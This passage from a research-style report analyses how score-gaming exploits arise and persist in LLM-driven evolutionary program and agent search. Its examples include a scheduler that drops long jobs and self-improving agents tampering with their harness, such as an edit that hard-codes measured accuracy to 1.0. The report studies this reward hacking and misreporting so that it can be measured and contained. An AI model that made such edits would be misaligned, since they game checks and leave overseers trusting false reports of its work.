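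Other parts of the design reduce the advantage of an exploit. For reviewing papers and grading mathematics, the search picks parents by their results on validation tasks, while the agents see only their results on separate training tasks. Memorising the training answers would therefore not make an agent more likely to be picked, though a trick that worked on any task of the same kind still would. When a run covers several kinds of task, the search uses the average score. If an exploit adds 0.6 to an agent's score in one domain and nothing in a second, the agent's average rises by only 0.3, and the first exploiting agent has a w of 3.3 instead of 8.2.

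In a preliminary experiment in *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues let the system rewrite its own parent-selection rule. The initial rule picked parents at random, and the newest agent's code chose the parents on each turn. The best agents scored 0.491 on test tasks, averaged over paper review and reward-function design for a simulated robot, compared with 0.428 when selection stayed random and 0.532 with the handcrafted rule. With five runs of each version, the differences were not statistically significant. In every run, the agents wrote a variant of the upper confidence bound, a standard rule that adds a bonus to options tried less often. Some also wrote rules with an adjustable temperature, like FunSearch's.

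The experiment measured the quality of the agents, but its design also removes a safeguard of the original DGM, in which an agent could gain offspring only through its score and a fixed rule. If agents control the choice of parents, one of them could contain code that favours its own relatives, and w would no longer have to depend on the score. The experiment did not find such code. The rules that Zhang and colleagues describe favour high scores, rarely used parents, diversity and recent entries, but not an agent's relatives.

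### Temperature in FunSearch

FunSearch uses a rule known as Boltzmann selection, which gives each option a weight of e^(score/T). T is called the temperature. At a high temperature, all options have similar weights, and at a low one the search almost always picks the best. The reproductive advantage depends only on the gap between the two scores:

w = e^(gap/T)

With a gap of 0.2 and a temperature of 0.1, w is e², or about 7.4. If the temperature falls to 0.05, w rises to about 55. With a gap of 0.6, such as between scores of 0.3 and 0.9, w is about 400 at a temperature of 0.1 and about 1.8 at a temperature of 1.

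Romera-Paredes and colleagues lower the temperature linearly from its starting value towards zero as an island fills with programs, then reset it and repeat. If the temperature starts at 0.1, a lead of 0.2 gives a w of 7.4 at the start of a cycle, 55 halfway through and nearly 3,000 at three-quarters. An exploit that appears late in a cycle therefore receives almost all the picks in its island until the temperature resets.

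The units of the score matter just as much. In the cap set problem, the score is the size of a set, so the smallest possible lead on a single input is 1, which gives a w of about 22,000 at a temperature of 0.1. The job-dropping scheduler leads the honest ones by 45 points, so at any temperature near 1 the search would effectively never choose an honest scheduler again. Dividing every score by 1,000 would keep the programs in the same order but shrink the lead to 0.045 and reduce w at a temperature of 1 to about 1.05. The DGM avoids this problem because its scores are always fractions of tasks solved.

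FunSearch applies the formula to clusters of programs. A cluster contains all the programs in an island that have the same score on every test input, and the search picks a cluster first, then a program within it. Suppose an island has nine honest clusters with equal scores and one exploiting cluster with a w of 7.4. The exploiting cluster receives 45 per cent of the picks, however many programs it contains. Because each prompt shows two programs, about 70 per cent of prompts would include the exploit if the two picks were independent.

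Clustering stops an exploit from being picked more often as more programs carry it, but only if those programs score identically. A job-dropping scheduler can still improve how it orders the ten remaining jobs, and every such improvement creates a new cluster. With 30 exploiting clusters against the same nine honest ones, the exploit would receive 96 per cent of the picks. Clustering therefore contains an exploit that always returns the same result much better than one that leaves room for improvement.

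### Islands and migration

According to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve divide their programs into islands because parent selection in a single population can settle too early on one high scorer. This division can also limit an exploit's spread. FunSearch picks an island uniformly at random before it uses any scores. With ten islands, an exploit confined to one can supply at most a tenth of the parents, however high its score.

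Periodic resets let the exploit spread beyond its island. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worst five of its ten islands and refills each with the best program from a randomly chosen survivor. If the exploit has the highest score of all, its island always survives. At the first reset, each emptied island has a one-in-five chance of receiving the exploit, so on average one does. The average number of islands with the exploit then doubles at each reset, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. Once at least five islands have it, all the survivors do, so the next reset copies it to every emptied island. At this average rate, the exploit occupies all ten islands after four resets, or 16 hours. It may take longer, since there is a 33 per cent chance that the first reset doesn't copy the exploit at all.

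Resets also help exploits that the language model seldom retains. FunSearch copies the seed program without having the model edit it, so the retention rate for this step is 1. An exploit with a qw below 1 can therefore stay rare within its own island and still reach every other island as a copied seed. The seed is at first the only program on the emptied island, so any honest programs that appear there must descend from it and have lost the exploit.

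Other systems move programs between islands without emptying any of them. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for ranking search results, regularly sends a top fraction of each island's programs to the adjacent islands. It doesn't send the same program twice, but an offspring that inherits the exploit on a new island counts as a different program and can be sent on. In a ring of ten islands that each send programs to both neighbours, an exploit can reach every island in five rounds of migration.

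The delay in an exploit's spread between islands depends on the time between migration rounds. If that time is much longer than the takeover time within an island, the exploit takes over an island and then can't spread further until the next round. If it is much shorter, the islands behave almost like a single population.

*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes its system, DeepEvolve, in enough detail to estimate w. By default, DeepEvolve keeps up to 25 algorithms on five islands. It picks the best algorithm on the current island with probability 0.7 and explores otherwise. If an island has five algorithms and exploration treats them equally, the best one becomes the parent 76 per cent of the time and each of the others 6 per cent. An exploit with the top score on its island therefore has a w of 12.7, regardless of its lead over the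 runner-up. DeepEvolve also copies an island's best program to neighbouring islands. Once an exploit has the top score in the whole search, it appears in every prompt, because prompts always include the best algorithm found so far, whichever program is the parent.

### Niche grids

AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve combine islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, a method that sorts programs into a grid by features other than their score. In RankEvolve, for example, the axes are code length and how much the text differs from the rest of the population. Each cell holds one program. A new program enters if its cell is empty or it scores higher than the program already there.

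In a grid that sorts programs by length and by how unusual they are, near-identical copies of an exploiting program compete for the same cell. Its descendants have to be longer, shorter or more unusual to occupy other cells. But language models routinely change a program's length, and an exploit that outscores every honest program wins any cell reached by a program that contains it. Neither axis measures whether a program performs the intended task, so no cell is reserved for honest programs. A grid that sorted schedulers by the number of jobs they schedule would put honest schedulers and those that drop jobs in different cells.

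In a grid, an exploit can spread without being favoured as a parent, because its carriers replace honest programs. Suppose a full grid has 100 cells and the search picks parents from them with equal chances, so w is exactly 1 and all the selection happens through replacement. One program has an exploit that beats every honest score, and offspring land in random cells. If q is 0.9, the exploit holds half the grid after about 510 offspring.

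Replacement also removes the growth threshold. If an offspring loses the exploit, its parent keeps its cell, and the weaker offspring usually displaces nothing. Even with q at 0.2, the exploit reaches half the grid after about 2,300 offspring. Real offspring tend to land close to their parents on the grid, so the exploit would spread more slowly than in these figures, but it would still spread.

*GAE* (2026) describes OpenEvolve as following this scheme, with one best program per cell. OpenEvolve adds the grid's top programs to the prompt separately from the parent. According to *ThetaEvolve*, OpenEvolve also keeps a list of the best programs across all islands and uses it when building on high scorers. If the search draws parents from that list regardless of island, an exploit can influence the whole run before any migration.

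AlphaEvolve's w is unknown. *ThetaEvolve* notes that the AlphaEvolve paper mentions MAP-Elites and islands as inspirations but gives no further details of the database. Georgiev and colleagues say that the search mutates "some of the better-performing programs", and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that only top-ranked correct programs return to the database. A higher score therefore helps, but these descriptions don't give the probabilities needed to calculate by how much.

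### Keeping the top N and always choosing the best

A simpler archive has a fixed number of places and admits a new program only if it scores higher than the worst one present. Suppose such an archive has 100 places, the search again picks parents with equal chances, and one program has an exploit that outscores all the others. Every offspring that keeps the exploit enters and replaces a program without it. With q at 0.9, every program in the archive has the exploit after about 510 offspring. After the same number, half the programs in the grid with random landings would still lack the exploit. The ceiling from the earlier formula doesn't apply to the simpler archive, because offspring that lose the exploit can't displace a program that has it.

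*CodeEvolve* (2025) compared a fixed list of top scorers with two kinds of niche grid on mathematical optimisation problems. The search surpassed AlphaEvolve's results only with the grids. The list therefore seems a poor choice even for a team that isn't worried about exploits, although the experiment didn't track how exploits spread.

Greedy selection is the extreme case because it always picks the highest-scoring entry as the parent. While an exploit is in second place, its w is zero. Once it takes first place, even by one test, w has no upper limit, and every new program descends from it until something scores higher. If an offspring loses the exploit, the search returns to the exploiting parent and tries again, so low retention wastes turns but doesn't remove the exploit.

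Zhang and colleagues tested a greedy version of the DGM against the standard one, which has a softer selection rule. The best agent from the greedy version solved 39.7 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and 30.0 per cent of the tasks in Polyglot, a set covering several programming languages. The best agent from the standard version solved 50.0 and 38.0 per cent. The Polyglot difference is four tasks out of 50, but the greedy result is also well below the average of 40.7 per cent from a separate check of three standard DGM runs, which had a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

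These results are from 2025 and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, and much stronger models have since appeared. They also measure the best agent's performance, not how many agents had an exploit. They do suggest that softer selection need not reduce performance, at least in this system. Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit to weaker agents that later became useful starting points. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and a greedy search would have abandoned both.

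Another version of the DGM kept no archive and always modified its most recent working agent. It reached only 23.0 per cent on SWE-bench and 14.0 per cent on Polyglot. Because scores do not affect which agent is modified next, an exploit persists only if each modification retains it. If the probability of retention, q, is 0.9, the exploit would survive ten modifications in a row 35 per cent of the time. Removing selection would therefore limit exploits, but it would also remove most of the improvement.

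The values of w in the table are calculated for an exploiting entry that scores 0.9 and an honest one that scores 0.3, unless the table gives other scores.

| Selection rule | How the search picks a parent | w (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| DGM | Sigmoid of score with midpoint 0.5, times 1/(1 + working children) | 8.2 with no children; 4.1 after one; 2.1 after three; 0 for a perfect score |
| Hyperagents | Same form, with the average of the top three scores as midpoint | 8.2 for the first exploiting agent; 49 with two; 202 with three or more |
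| FunSearch, within an island | Cluster weight e^(score/T) | At T = 0.1: 7.4 for a gap of 0.2, about 400 for a gap of 0.6 |
| DeepEvolve, island of five | Best entry with probability 0.7, otherwise an equal chance for each (assumed) | 12.7 for the top entry, whatever its lead |
| Niche grid or top N, with parents picked at equal chances | 1/(number of entries) | 1, but the exploit also spreads by replacing honest entries |
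| AlphaEvolve | Favours higher scores; probabilities unpublished | Unknown |
| Greedy | Always the highest score | No upper limit once the exploit leads |
| Most recent agent only | Ignores the score | No selection for the exploit |

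## Do the offspring of an exploiting program keep the exploit?

Offspring probably keep the exploit in most cases, because the search copies the parent's code into the offspring and the language model changes only part of it. The evidence for this is indirect. Researchers have measured how closely offspring resemble their parents, how accurately a small model copies text, and how long suspicious edits last in the ancestry of the best agents, but none of these studies measured the retention rate, q, for an exploit.

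Even the strongest selection can't spread a feature that disables every offspring. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes a population of 100 very small language models that reproduced by training their own successors. In one experiment, the models that reproduced fastest became parents most often. One mutant reproduced very fast because it barely trained its successors, and it took 99 of the 100 parent places in one generation. None of its offspring could reproduce, so the population died out. The mutant's reproductive advantage, w, was very large, but its retention rate among working offspring was zero.

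### Code, prompts and notes

Offspring inherit exploits mainly through their parent's code. In both AlphaEvolve and Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), offspring keep the parent's code except where an edit changes it.

Suppose a scheduler has 200 lines and each edit rewrites 20 consecutive lines at a random position. An edit would touch a one-line exploit in the middle of the program about 11 per cent of the time, so q, the chance that an offspring keeps the exploit, would be at least 0.89. An edit would touch a 20-line exploit there about 22 per cent of the time. Even when an edit touches the exploit, the model might write it back in. In FunSearch, the model writes each function afresh, so an exploit survives only if the model writes it again.

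Code copied from the parent raises q, but it doesn't spread an exploit beyond the parent's lineage. An exploit can reach another lineage through the other archive entries in a prompt, because the model may copy from them. These entries can also raise q by giving the model more examples of an exploit the parent already has.

Agents can also leave notes and tools for their successors. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026), a coding agent worked on improving a program over 15 sessions. In each session, the agent's only memory of earlier work was the code, tools and notes saved by the previous session. If one session saved a note that dropping long jobs had raised the score, a later session could restore the exploit after an edit had removed it. Notes can therefore raise q or bring back an exploit that has been missing for a generation.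 They can carry it into another lineage only if agents there can read them.

Liang and colleagues block part of this route. Their software restores the agent's instruction file, including its values and safety rules, to the original text before every session, so no change to that file carries over. In a variant where the agent could revise its own values, the choice of starting values made less difference to performance.

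### Do offspring resemble the programs in the prompt?

Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of inheritance through the prompt alone in *Language Model Crossover*. They showed a model a few short strings of ones and zeros and treated its continuation as the offspring. In some prompts, every parent was one change away from a string of all ones, and in others, one change away from all zeros. The offspring stayed near their parents. Those with parents near all ones differed in significantly fewer positions from the all-ones string than from the all-zeros string, and the reverse held for the other group (p < 0.001).

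Copying a pattern from examples requires neither a large model nor an instruction to preserve it, since this model had 800 million parameters and received no such instruction. But all the parents in each prompt shared the pattern, and an exploit that appears in only one of several examples may be harder to retain.

The number of parents in the prompt also affected copying. In a related test, Meyerson and colleagues got the most new strings with four parents, while five more often produced an exact duplicate of one of them. When they used the method to evolve formulas that fit a dataset, one run settled fairly quickly on a core expression, then spent much of its 5,000 generations tuning the constants and adding terms. Selection helped preserve that core, so its survival doesn't show how often offspring kept it. But an exploit built into such a core could last just as long.

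Whether offspring keep an exploit may also depend on where it is in the program. In *An Evolutionary Framework for Automatic Optimization Benchmark Generation via Large Language Models*, Ono, Harada and Miura (2026) evolved one-line formulas to serve as test problems on which one optimisation algorithm beats another. Offspring tended to keep the first part of a parent's formula and change the later part, especially when the prompt showed two parents. They attribute this to the parents' formulas having similar first parts. The model may therefore be keeping what its examples share, wherever it appears.

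If the same pattern holds in longer programs, it would favour the exploit in the scheduling example, because the line that drops long jobs would naturally come before the code that orders the remaining ones. The model's most common edits would also favour the exploit. They changed constants or variable indices, or added new terms, which leaves most existing code in place. Deletions and substitutions of functions were less common. But a small edit can still disable an exploit. If the scheduler drops jobs longer than 10 seconds and the model raises that limit to 10,000, the line remains but no longer drops anything.

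### Exact copies and surviving features

Hintze measured copying much more directly, in a system where language models reproduce. Each model has about 1.2 million parameters and is trained to output a single text of 1,791 bytes, which is also the program that trains the next model. When the parent writes out the text for its offspring, any mistake becomes a mutation.

In three generations of 20 offspring each, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies of their parent. The other 17 all had lethal mutations. One of these offspring saved the new model under a misspelled file name, so the surrounding system could not find it.

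Since none of these mutants survived, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the program copies but never runs. A mutation then harmlessly changed "ever" to "evs." in a comment. All 20 of the mutant's offspring had the change, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them. With only 40 offspring tested, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the retention rate runs from 91 to 100 per cent.

In the first experiment, 72 per cent of offspring were exact copies of the whole program. If copying errors had fallen evenly across the text, about 99 per cent would have kept a feature as short as a 40-byte line unchanged. This figure is approximate, because real copying errors can come in bursts.

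In a longer experiment, Hintze followed one lineage whose text contained 100 facts that selection ignored. After 300 steps, 26 of the fact lines had changed, so each line had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing at each step. But the model still answered 84 of the 100 questions, so at least ten of the changed lines still conveyed their facts. An exploit can also survive a change to its text, so searching for the original wording would underestimate q.

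These copying rates don't transfer to program search, because Hintze's models learn to repeat a text, while the model in AlphaEvolve is prompted to improve a program. It may remove the exploit because it looks like a bug, or delete it while rewriting a function for an unrelated reason.

Retention can also evolve. In a population of 100 that started from a deliberately poor copier, the average rate of exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent in 16 generations. Two mutations that improved copying spread through the whole population. In AlphaEvolve, the evolving programs don't control how the model edits them, so they can't directly evolve better retention. In the DGM, the parent's code does the editing, so an agent whose code favoured small, cautious changes would pass on more of its features, including any exploit.

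### Why a score can be a poor guide to descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested the DGM's assumption that higher-scoring agents produce better descendants, and found only a weak relationship. On two coding benchmarks, the scores that guide the DGM and a similar system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, had correlations of between 0.27 and 0.44 with the long-run success of each agent's descendants. Even at 0.44, the score accounts for only about 19 per cent of the variation in that success.

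Wang and colleagues got better results from a measure based on an agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Their estimate pools every test that members of the clade have passed or failed, and it had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with long-run success. Unlike an agent's own score, it includes the results of any existing descendants.

Offspring can inherit an exploit intact even though the correlations are weak. Long-run success depends on many parts of an agent's code, on later modifications and on luck in testing, while an exploit can be one short block of code that stays unchanged throughout.

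Suppose half the agents in an archive have an exploit that adds 0.1 to every score, and all their descendants keep it. The agents' scores also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and so do their best descendants' scores. If these other sources of variation are unrelated, the correlation between an agent's score and its best descendant's score is only 0.2, even though q is 1. The slope in the breeder's equation can differ from q for the same reason.

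Choosing parents by clade also makes an exploit's advantage depend on whether descendants keep it. Suppose an exploiting agent passes 54 of 60 tests and has five descendants, each tested on 60 tasks. If all five keep the exploit and also pass 54, the clade's pass rate is 90 per cent. If they all lose it and pass 18 each, the rate falls to 40 per cent, and the search is much less likely to choose parents from that family. The Huxley-Gödel Machine could therefore abandon an exploit that descendants tend to lose, even when a search based on individual scores would keep choosing the agent that has it. It gives no such protection when descendants reliably keep the exploit.

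### Traits that cross between lineages

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a way for agents in separate lineages to combine their strengths. The search finds a task that agents from two lineages have attempted and that at least one of them failed. It gives the logs of both attempts to the agent chosen for modification. If that agent failed and the other succeeded, it tries to identify what the successful agent did differently and build that behaviour into its own code. The search does not copy files from one agent into the other.

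An agent that passes a task with an exploit can therefore serve as an example for agents that attempted the task honestly and failed. The exploit spreads to one of these agents only if it appears in the log and that agent manages to recreate it. It would then look like a new invention in the parentage record.

On 60 tasks from the Polyglot benchmark, the full system raised an agent's score from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent, but only to 74.6 per cent when Liu and colleagues switched off this kind of transfer between lineages. They had the resources for only a few independent runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. They didn't track exploits, but they warn that a faulty or adversarial edit can persist in later descendants, and they ran their agents in isolated containers without network access.

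Program searches can combine lineages by showing the model two parents. In one of Ono and colleagues' runs, a cross between formulas from different lineages helped to produce the best result. If only one parent has an exploit, the offspring might take that part of the program from the other. But an exploiting program also has twice as many chances to appear in a prompt that shows two programs instead of one, so combining parents does not necessarily halve the rate at which the exploit spreads.

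Let c be the probability that an offspring has the exploit when one of the two programs shown contains it. If the search picks both programs using the same probabilities, a rare exploit's share changes by a factor of about 2cw in each generation, which equals w when c is one half. If the model prefers to copy from the higher-scoring example, c may be well above one half. An exploit could then spread even if the search picked programs at random (w = 1). With c at 0.7, for example, its share would grow by 40 per cent per generation while it was rare. Such a preference is plausible in FunSearch because its prompts present the better program as the later version, but no study described here measures c.

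### Tampering that persists in real runs

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) provides the closest evidence on exploits themselves. An agent's harness is the code that surrounds its language model, runs tasks, records results and passes information to later versions. Wang, Zhang and Shao looked for edits that made an agent appear better without improving it, or that broke a rule such as keeping records accurate. One example is a two-line edit that replaces the measured accuracy with a fixed value of 1.0.

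The audit covered published runs from five systems. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, examined the edits from each iteration and reported suspected tampering. The last column shows the average number of these findings still active in the ancestry of the best agent at the end of a run.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding (%) | Findings in the best agent's ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6 | Unknown, because the records lack parentage |
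| Hyperagents | 73.6 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3 | 0.3 |

In the DGM and Hyperagents runs, which lasted 80 to 100 iterations, some tampering from the first ten iterations was still active in the final best agent. Runs of 20 iterations or fewer accumulated much less tampering, and some of AFlow's final agents had no findings in their ancestry.

The counts depend on an imperfect auditor. In tests with planted edits, it found 74.9 per cent of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless edits. At that error rate, an iteration with ten separate harmless edits would have a 48 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Ordinary edits probably cause fewer false alarms, because Wang and colleagues designed the harmless ones to resemble tampering. Some findings may also not be exploits, since a record can be inaccurate without raising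 a score.

These counts would not measure q even if the auditor made no mistakes. The audit traced the ancestors of the best agents, so it covered lineages that selection had favoured. If a tampering edit raised scores, agents that lost it were less likely to be among those ancestors. The edit could therefore persist for many generations in the audited lineages even if many offspring lost it.

Iterations also differ from generations, because the DGM can return to any agent in its archive. An agent made on iteration 80 might be only five modifications away from one made on iteration 5. If q is 0.9, an edit has a 59 per cent chance of surviving five modifications, but only a 0.02 per cent chance of surviving 80. An edit that lasted from the start of a run to the end may therefore have been copied far fewer times than there were iterations.

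The same archives could still provide a rough estimate of q. A researcher would take every parent with a confirmed exploit and check all its recorded children for the exploit, including those that never became parents. The DGM suits this because its archive keeps working agents that score worse than their parents. The estimate would leave out children that could no longer edit code, and some parents would contribute far more children than others.

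### How to measure q directly

A better test would produce many offspring from one exploiting parent, without selection. A researcher could take a job-dropping scheduler from a real run, confirm the exploit by hand, and have the model make 100 separate edits to that same program. The researcher would count every offspring, whatever its score. The model, instructions and information in the prompt should match those of the original search, because any of them could affect what the model keeps.

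The check should test for the exploit's effect, since its wording and the score are both unreliable. An offspring might keep the exploit but score poorly because it orders the remaining jobs badly. For the scheduler, the check means giving each offspring 100 jobs and counting how many appear in its schedule. Offspring that don't run should be counted separately. If 80 of 100 offspring run and 72 of those drop jobs, the retention rate is 90 per cent among working programs and 72 per cent among all attempts. Either figure can go into the growth formula, but the reproductive advantage and the invention rate must be calculated on the same basis.

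A control would show how much of the result comes from inheritance. The researcher would remove the exploit from the parent, leave the rest of its code unchanged, and have the model edit this version 100 times too. If 20 of its offspring drop jobs, the invention rate, μ, is 0.2. A retention rate of 0.9 would then reflect both the copied code and the model's tendency to produce the exploit even when the parent lacks it.

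Changing one part of the set-up at a time would separate the routes of inheritance. The other programs in the prompt could all be free of exploits in one group and all contain them in another, and a third group could include the parent's notes. The test would also need several parents with different exploits, since a one-line filter may survive much more often than a trick that depends on several functions. To see whether retention changes as edits accumulate, the researcher could pick one exploiting offspring at random, edit it another 100 times, and repeat this for ten generations.

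The number of offspring needed depends on how strongly selection favours the exploit. If 18 of 20 keep it, the 95 per cent confidence interval for q runs from about 70 to 97 per cent, which is enough to show that an exploit with a w of 8.2 would grow. An exploit with a w of 1.1 needs a retention rate of 91 per cent to grow. Even if 90 of 100 offspring kept it, the interval would run from 83 to 94 per cent, too wide to show whether the rate is above that threshold. Distinguishing a true rate of 93 per cent from the threshold would take roughly 600 offspring.

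## How does mutation by a language model differ from random mutation?

A language model can make several related changes to a program in one edit, so it can produce exploits that random mutation would almost never find. Its edits also tend to return to the same few forms of program much more than random edits do. Both differences affect how often an exploit arises and how reliably offspring keep it.

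Random mutation supplied most of the variation in evolutionary search before language models. In genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, a program is usually stored as a tree of operations and values. Mutation replaces a randomly chosen part of the tree with a random alternative, regardless of the program's purpose. Random mutation and mutation by a language model can differ in the share of offspring that still work, the size and direction of the changes, and the chance of finding an exploit that needs several coordinated edits.

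### How many offspring still work

Random changes to ordinary source code often break it, as the lethal copying errors in Hintze's first experiment showed.

Genetic programming avoids some of this damage by restricting the language. In *Evolutionary thoughts*, Jimeno Yepes and Barnard (2025) evolved small programs that process lists of numbers. Every part of a program had a declared type, and a random replacement had to match the type of the part it replaced, so the offspring was always valid. They also used a language model for some mutations. It sometimes wrote invalid ones, and they then prompted it again, up to three times. In a restricted language, random mutation can therefore produce a higher share of valid offspring than a language model, although a valid program may still do nothing useful.

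The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) edits unrestricted Python code. On SWE-bench, 51.3 per cent of the agents it generated could still edit code, or 41 in a run of 80. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make every modification, the share was only 32.5 per cent, or 26 in a run of 80. The share was also 32.5 per cent in the version without an archive, where agents did modify themselves, so self-modification alone doesn't explain the higher figure. The results show that the code around the model and the choice of parents matter, but they don't show how a language model compares with random mutation, because a model wrote the edits in all three versions.

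More working offspring help both exploits and their honest rivals, but they also let selection act for longer in a run with a fixed number of turns. In an archive that deletes nothing, a rare exploit with a qw of 1.8 would end with a share about 1.4 times as large if the run added 41 working agents to the first one than if it added 26.

### The size of a change

In genetic programming, the mutation rule determines the size of a change. Replacing a single value is a small edit, while replacing a branch near the root of the tree can discard most of the program.

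A search that uses a language model can request the size of a mutation in words. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) evolved Python programs that build simulated walking robots. They used a model trained on changes that programmers had made on GitHub, each with a short message describing the change. For each mutation, the search gave the model one of three such messages, requesting a general change to the main function 40 per cent of the time, a change to its parameters 30 per cent of the time, and a "small change" the remaining 30 per cent.

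Models don't always stay within such limits. One mathematician interviewed by Bäuerle and colleagues found that when asked to update one function in an AlphaEvolve experiment, an AI assistant sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code. The assistant sets up experiments and does not write the offspring, but a model that writes offspring could make the same mistake.

An exploit is more likely to survive a large edit if a language model makes the edit than if the edit is random. Suppose half of all edits replace the lines that contain an exploit. Random replacements would almost never reproduce the exploit, so the retention rate, q, would be about 0.5. A model reads the old lines before writing new ones. If it writes the exploit back in for four out of five of those edits, q is 0.9.

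### The direction of a change

Random mutation changes the good and bad parts of a program alike, and selection then keeps the better variants. A language model can aim its edits at a goal because it reads the code, the task description and often the results of earlier tests. Jimeno Yepes and Barnard, for instance, showed their model the examples on which a program had failed.

A model's edits can also have a direction nobody requested. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models edit programs repeatedly without selection. The programs controlled an agent on a grid, for example by turning it left at a wall and otherwise moving it forward. They were written in a small language with three control-flow commands and a short list of tests, directions and actions.

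At each step, the model received the current program and the list of allowed commands, and wrote one variant. A valid variant became the next program in the chain, regardless of how well it controlled the agent. If the variant was invalid, the model tried again. Each chain continued for 300 accepted edits.

Gurkan and colleagues counted the different programs in each chain and the different structures, ignoring details such as whether the agent turned left or right when counting structures. For comparison, they ran 150 chains of random mutation from the same starting programs, replacing a randomly chosen part with a random new branch at each step. Each of these chains visited about 270 programs and 143 structures.

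In the main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite edited three starting programs under 50 differently worded instructions, giving another 150 chains. In 71 per cent of the chains, the model produced fewer than 100 different programs. In 87 per cent, it produced fewer than 20 structures, and the median chain visited only about 10. For most instructions, new programs appeared mainly in the first 50 to 100 steps. After that, the model kept returning to earlier ones, even though its prompt showed only the current program. One chain spent most of its 300 steps alternating between the same two programs.

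The wording of the instruction had a large effect that was hard to predict. Gurkan and colleagues chose four instructions that had given very different results and ran each 30 more times from one starting program.

| Source of the edits | Different programs per chain | Different structures per chain |
|---|---|---|
| Model told to include "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Model told to make "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
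| Model told to produce a "slightly restructured" program | 44 | 16 |
| Model told to apply a "small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |
| Random mutation, from three starting programs | about 270 | 143 |

The choice of model also mattered. Across seven models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, Claude Sonnet 4 produced the least variety, with as few as six programs and a single structure in a chain, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced the most, with up to 301 programs, including the starting one, and 225 structures. Reasoning increased variety in both models that Gurkan and colleagues tested with and without it. Each model ran only once per instruction, so its exact place in this range is uncertain. But these results suggest that stronger models and reasoning reduce convergence. If so, chains from the best current systems would converge less than the average chain from Gemini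 3.1 Flash Lite.

The small language also limits how far the results apply, because models have seen far more Python in training and may vary it more freely. The study compared only the text of programs, so two structures it counted as different might behave identically. Because invalid variants led to another attempt, the chains don't show what share of a model's first attempts were valid.

Searches with selection have narrowed in a similar way. Jimeno Yepes and Barnard noticed that their model's mutations tended to reduce the population's diversity, so they gave the model fewer programs to mutate and left the rest to random mutation. They did not report how large the effect was.

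Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, measured diversity in 12 versions of a model-driven search on five tasks. They converted each solution into a list of numbers that represents its content and measured how similar the lists were. New solutions became more alike as a search went on, and they were less varied than solutions from a model that edited the starting program many times independently. Selection and the earlier solutions in the prompt could both have contributed to this narrowing. The chains that Gurkan and colleagues ran had neither, so they are better evidence about the model itself.

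### How convergence affects retention and invention

Convergence can raise q, because if a model keeps returning to a structure that contains an exploit, nearly all offspring will have the exploit. When the model was told to apply a small mutation, the chains visited fewer than two structures on average, so an exploit built into the control flow could have lasted for all 300 steps even without selection.

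An exploit that depends on a detail is less likely to survive mutation, because the model kept changing details within the same structure. Suppose the model were in a loop of two programs and only one contained the exploit. While the loop lasted, an exploiting parent would always have honest offspring, so q would be 0, and an honest parent would always have exploiting offspring, so the invention rate, μ, would be 1.

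Convergence can also remove an exploit that is not part of any form the model usually produces, because later edits lead away from it. This could take many steps, so an agent only five modifications from the start of its lineage may still have features that would disappear over a chain of 300.

The effect on μ depends on whether the exploit is part of one of those usual forms. Suppose a model's edits lead equally often to ten structures. If one of them contains the exploit, about a tenth of honest parents' offspring acquire it, so μ is about 0.1. If none of them does, μ is close to zero, and running the search for longer hardly improves the chance of finding the exploit. A chain of 300 edits that produces 52 different programs gives a new exploit at most 52 chances to appear. Random mutation might find a particular exploit much less often, but it rules out fewer exploits.

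Convergence may make the job-dropping scheduler a more common exploit. Ordinary scheduling code often contains time limits, so a model's training data probably includes many rules that skip long jobs. Programs that redefine what a list is are probably much rarer in that data.

### Exploits that need several edits at once

Suppose an exploit needs three specific edits, and a random mutation makes each of them with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the edits are independent, the chance that one offspring contains all three is

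1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

A search that tested a million offspring would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the exploit.

If each edit raises the score by itself, the search can keep each one as it finds it. A search that always builds on the best program so far needs on average about 333 offspring to find any one of the three edits, another 500 to find either of the remaining two, and another 1,000 to find the last. The total is about 1,800 offspring instead of a billion. The exploits that random mutation fails to find are therefore mainly those whose parts are useless until all of them are present.

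A model that writes one part of an idea is likely to write the rest, so its edits are not independent. Suppose it tries the exploit in one edit out of 200 and gets all three parts right half the time. One offspring in 400 would then contain the complete exploit, 2.5 million times as many as with random mutation. These rates are invented to illustrate how much coordination can matter.

Lehman and colleagues tested coordination directly in 2022 by comparing how well the two methods repaired bugs. They took a short function that adds four bits and returns 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd, then introduced up to five bugs. The first four bugs each gave one of the input variables a wrong name, and the fifth made the function divide by three instead of two when taking the remainder. An attempt succeeded only if it turned the faulty function into one that passed its tests.

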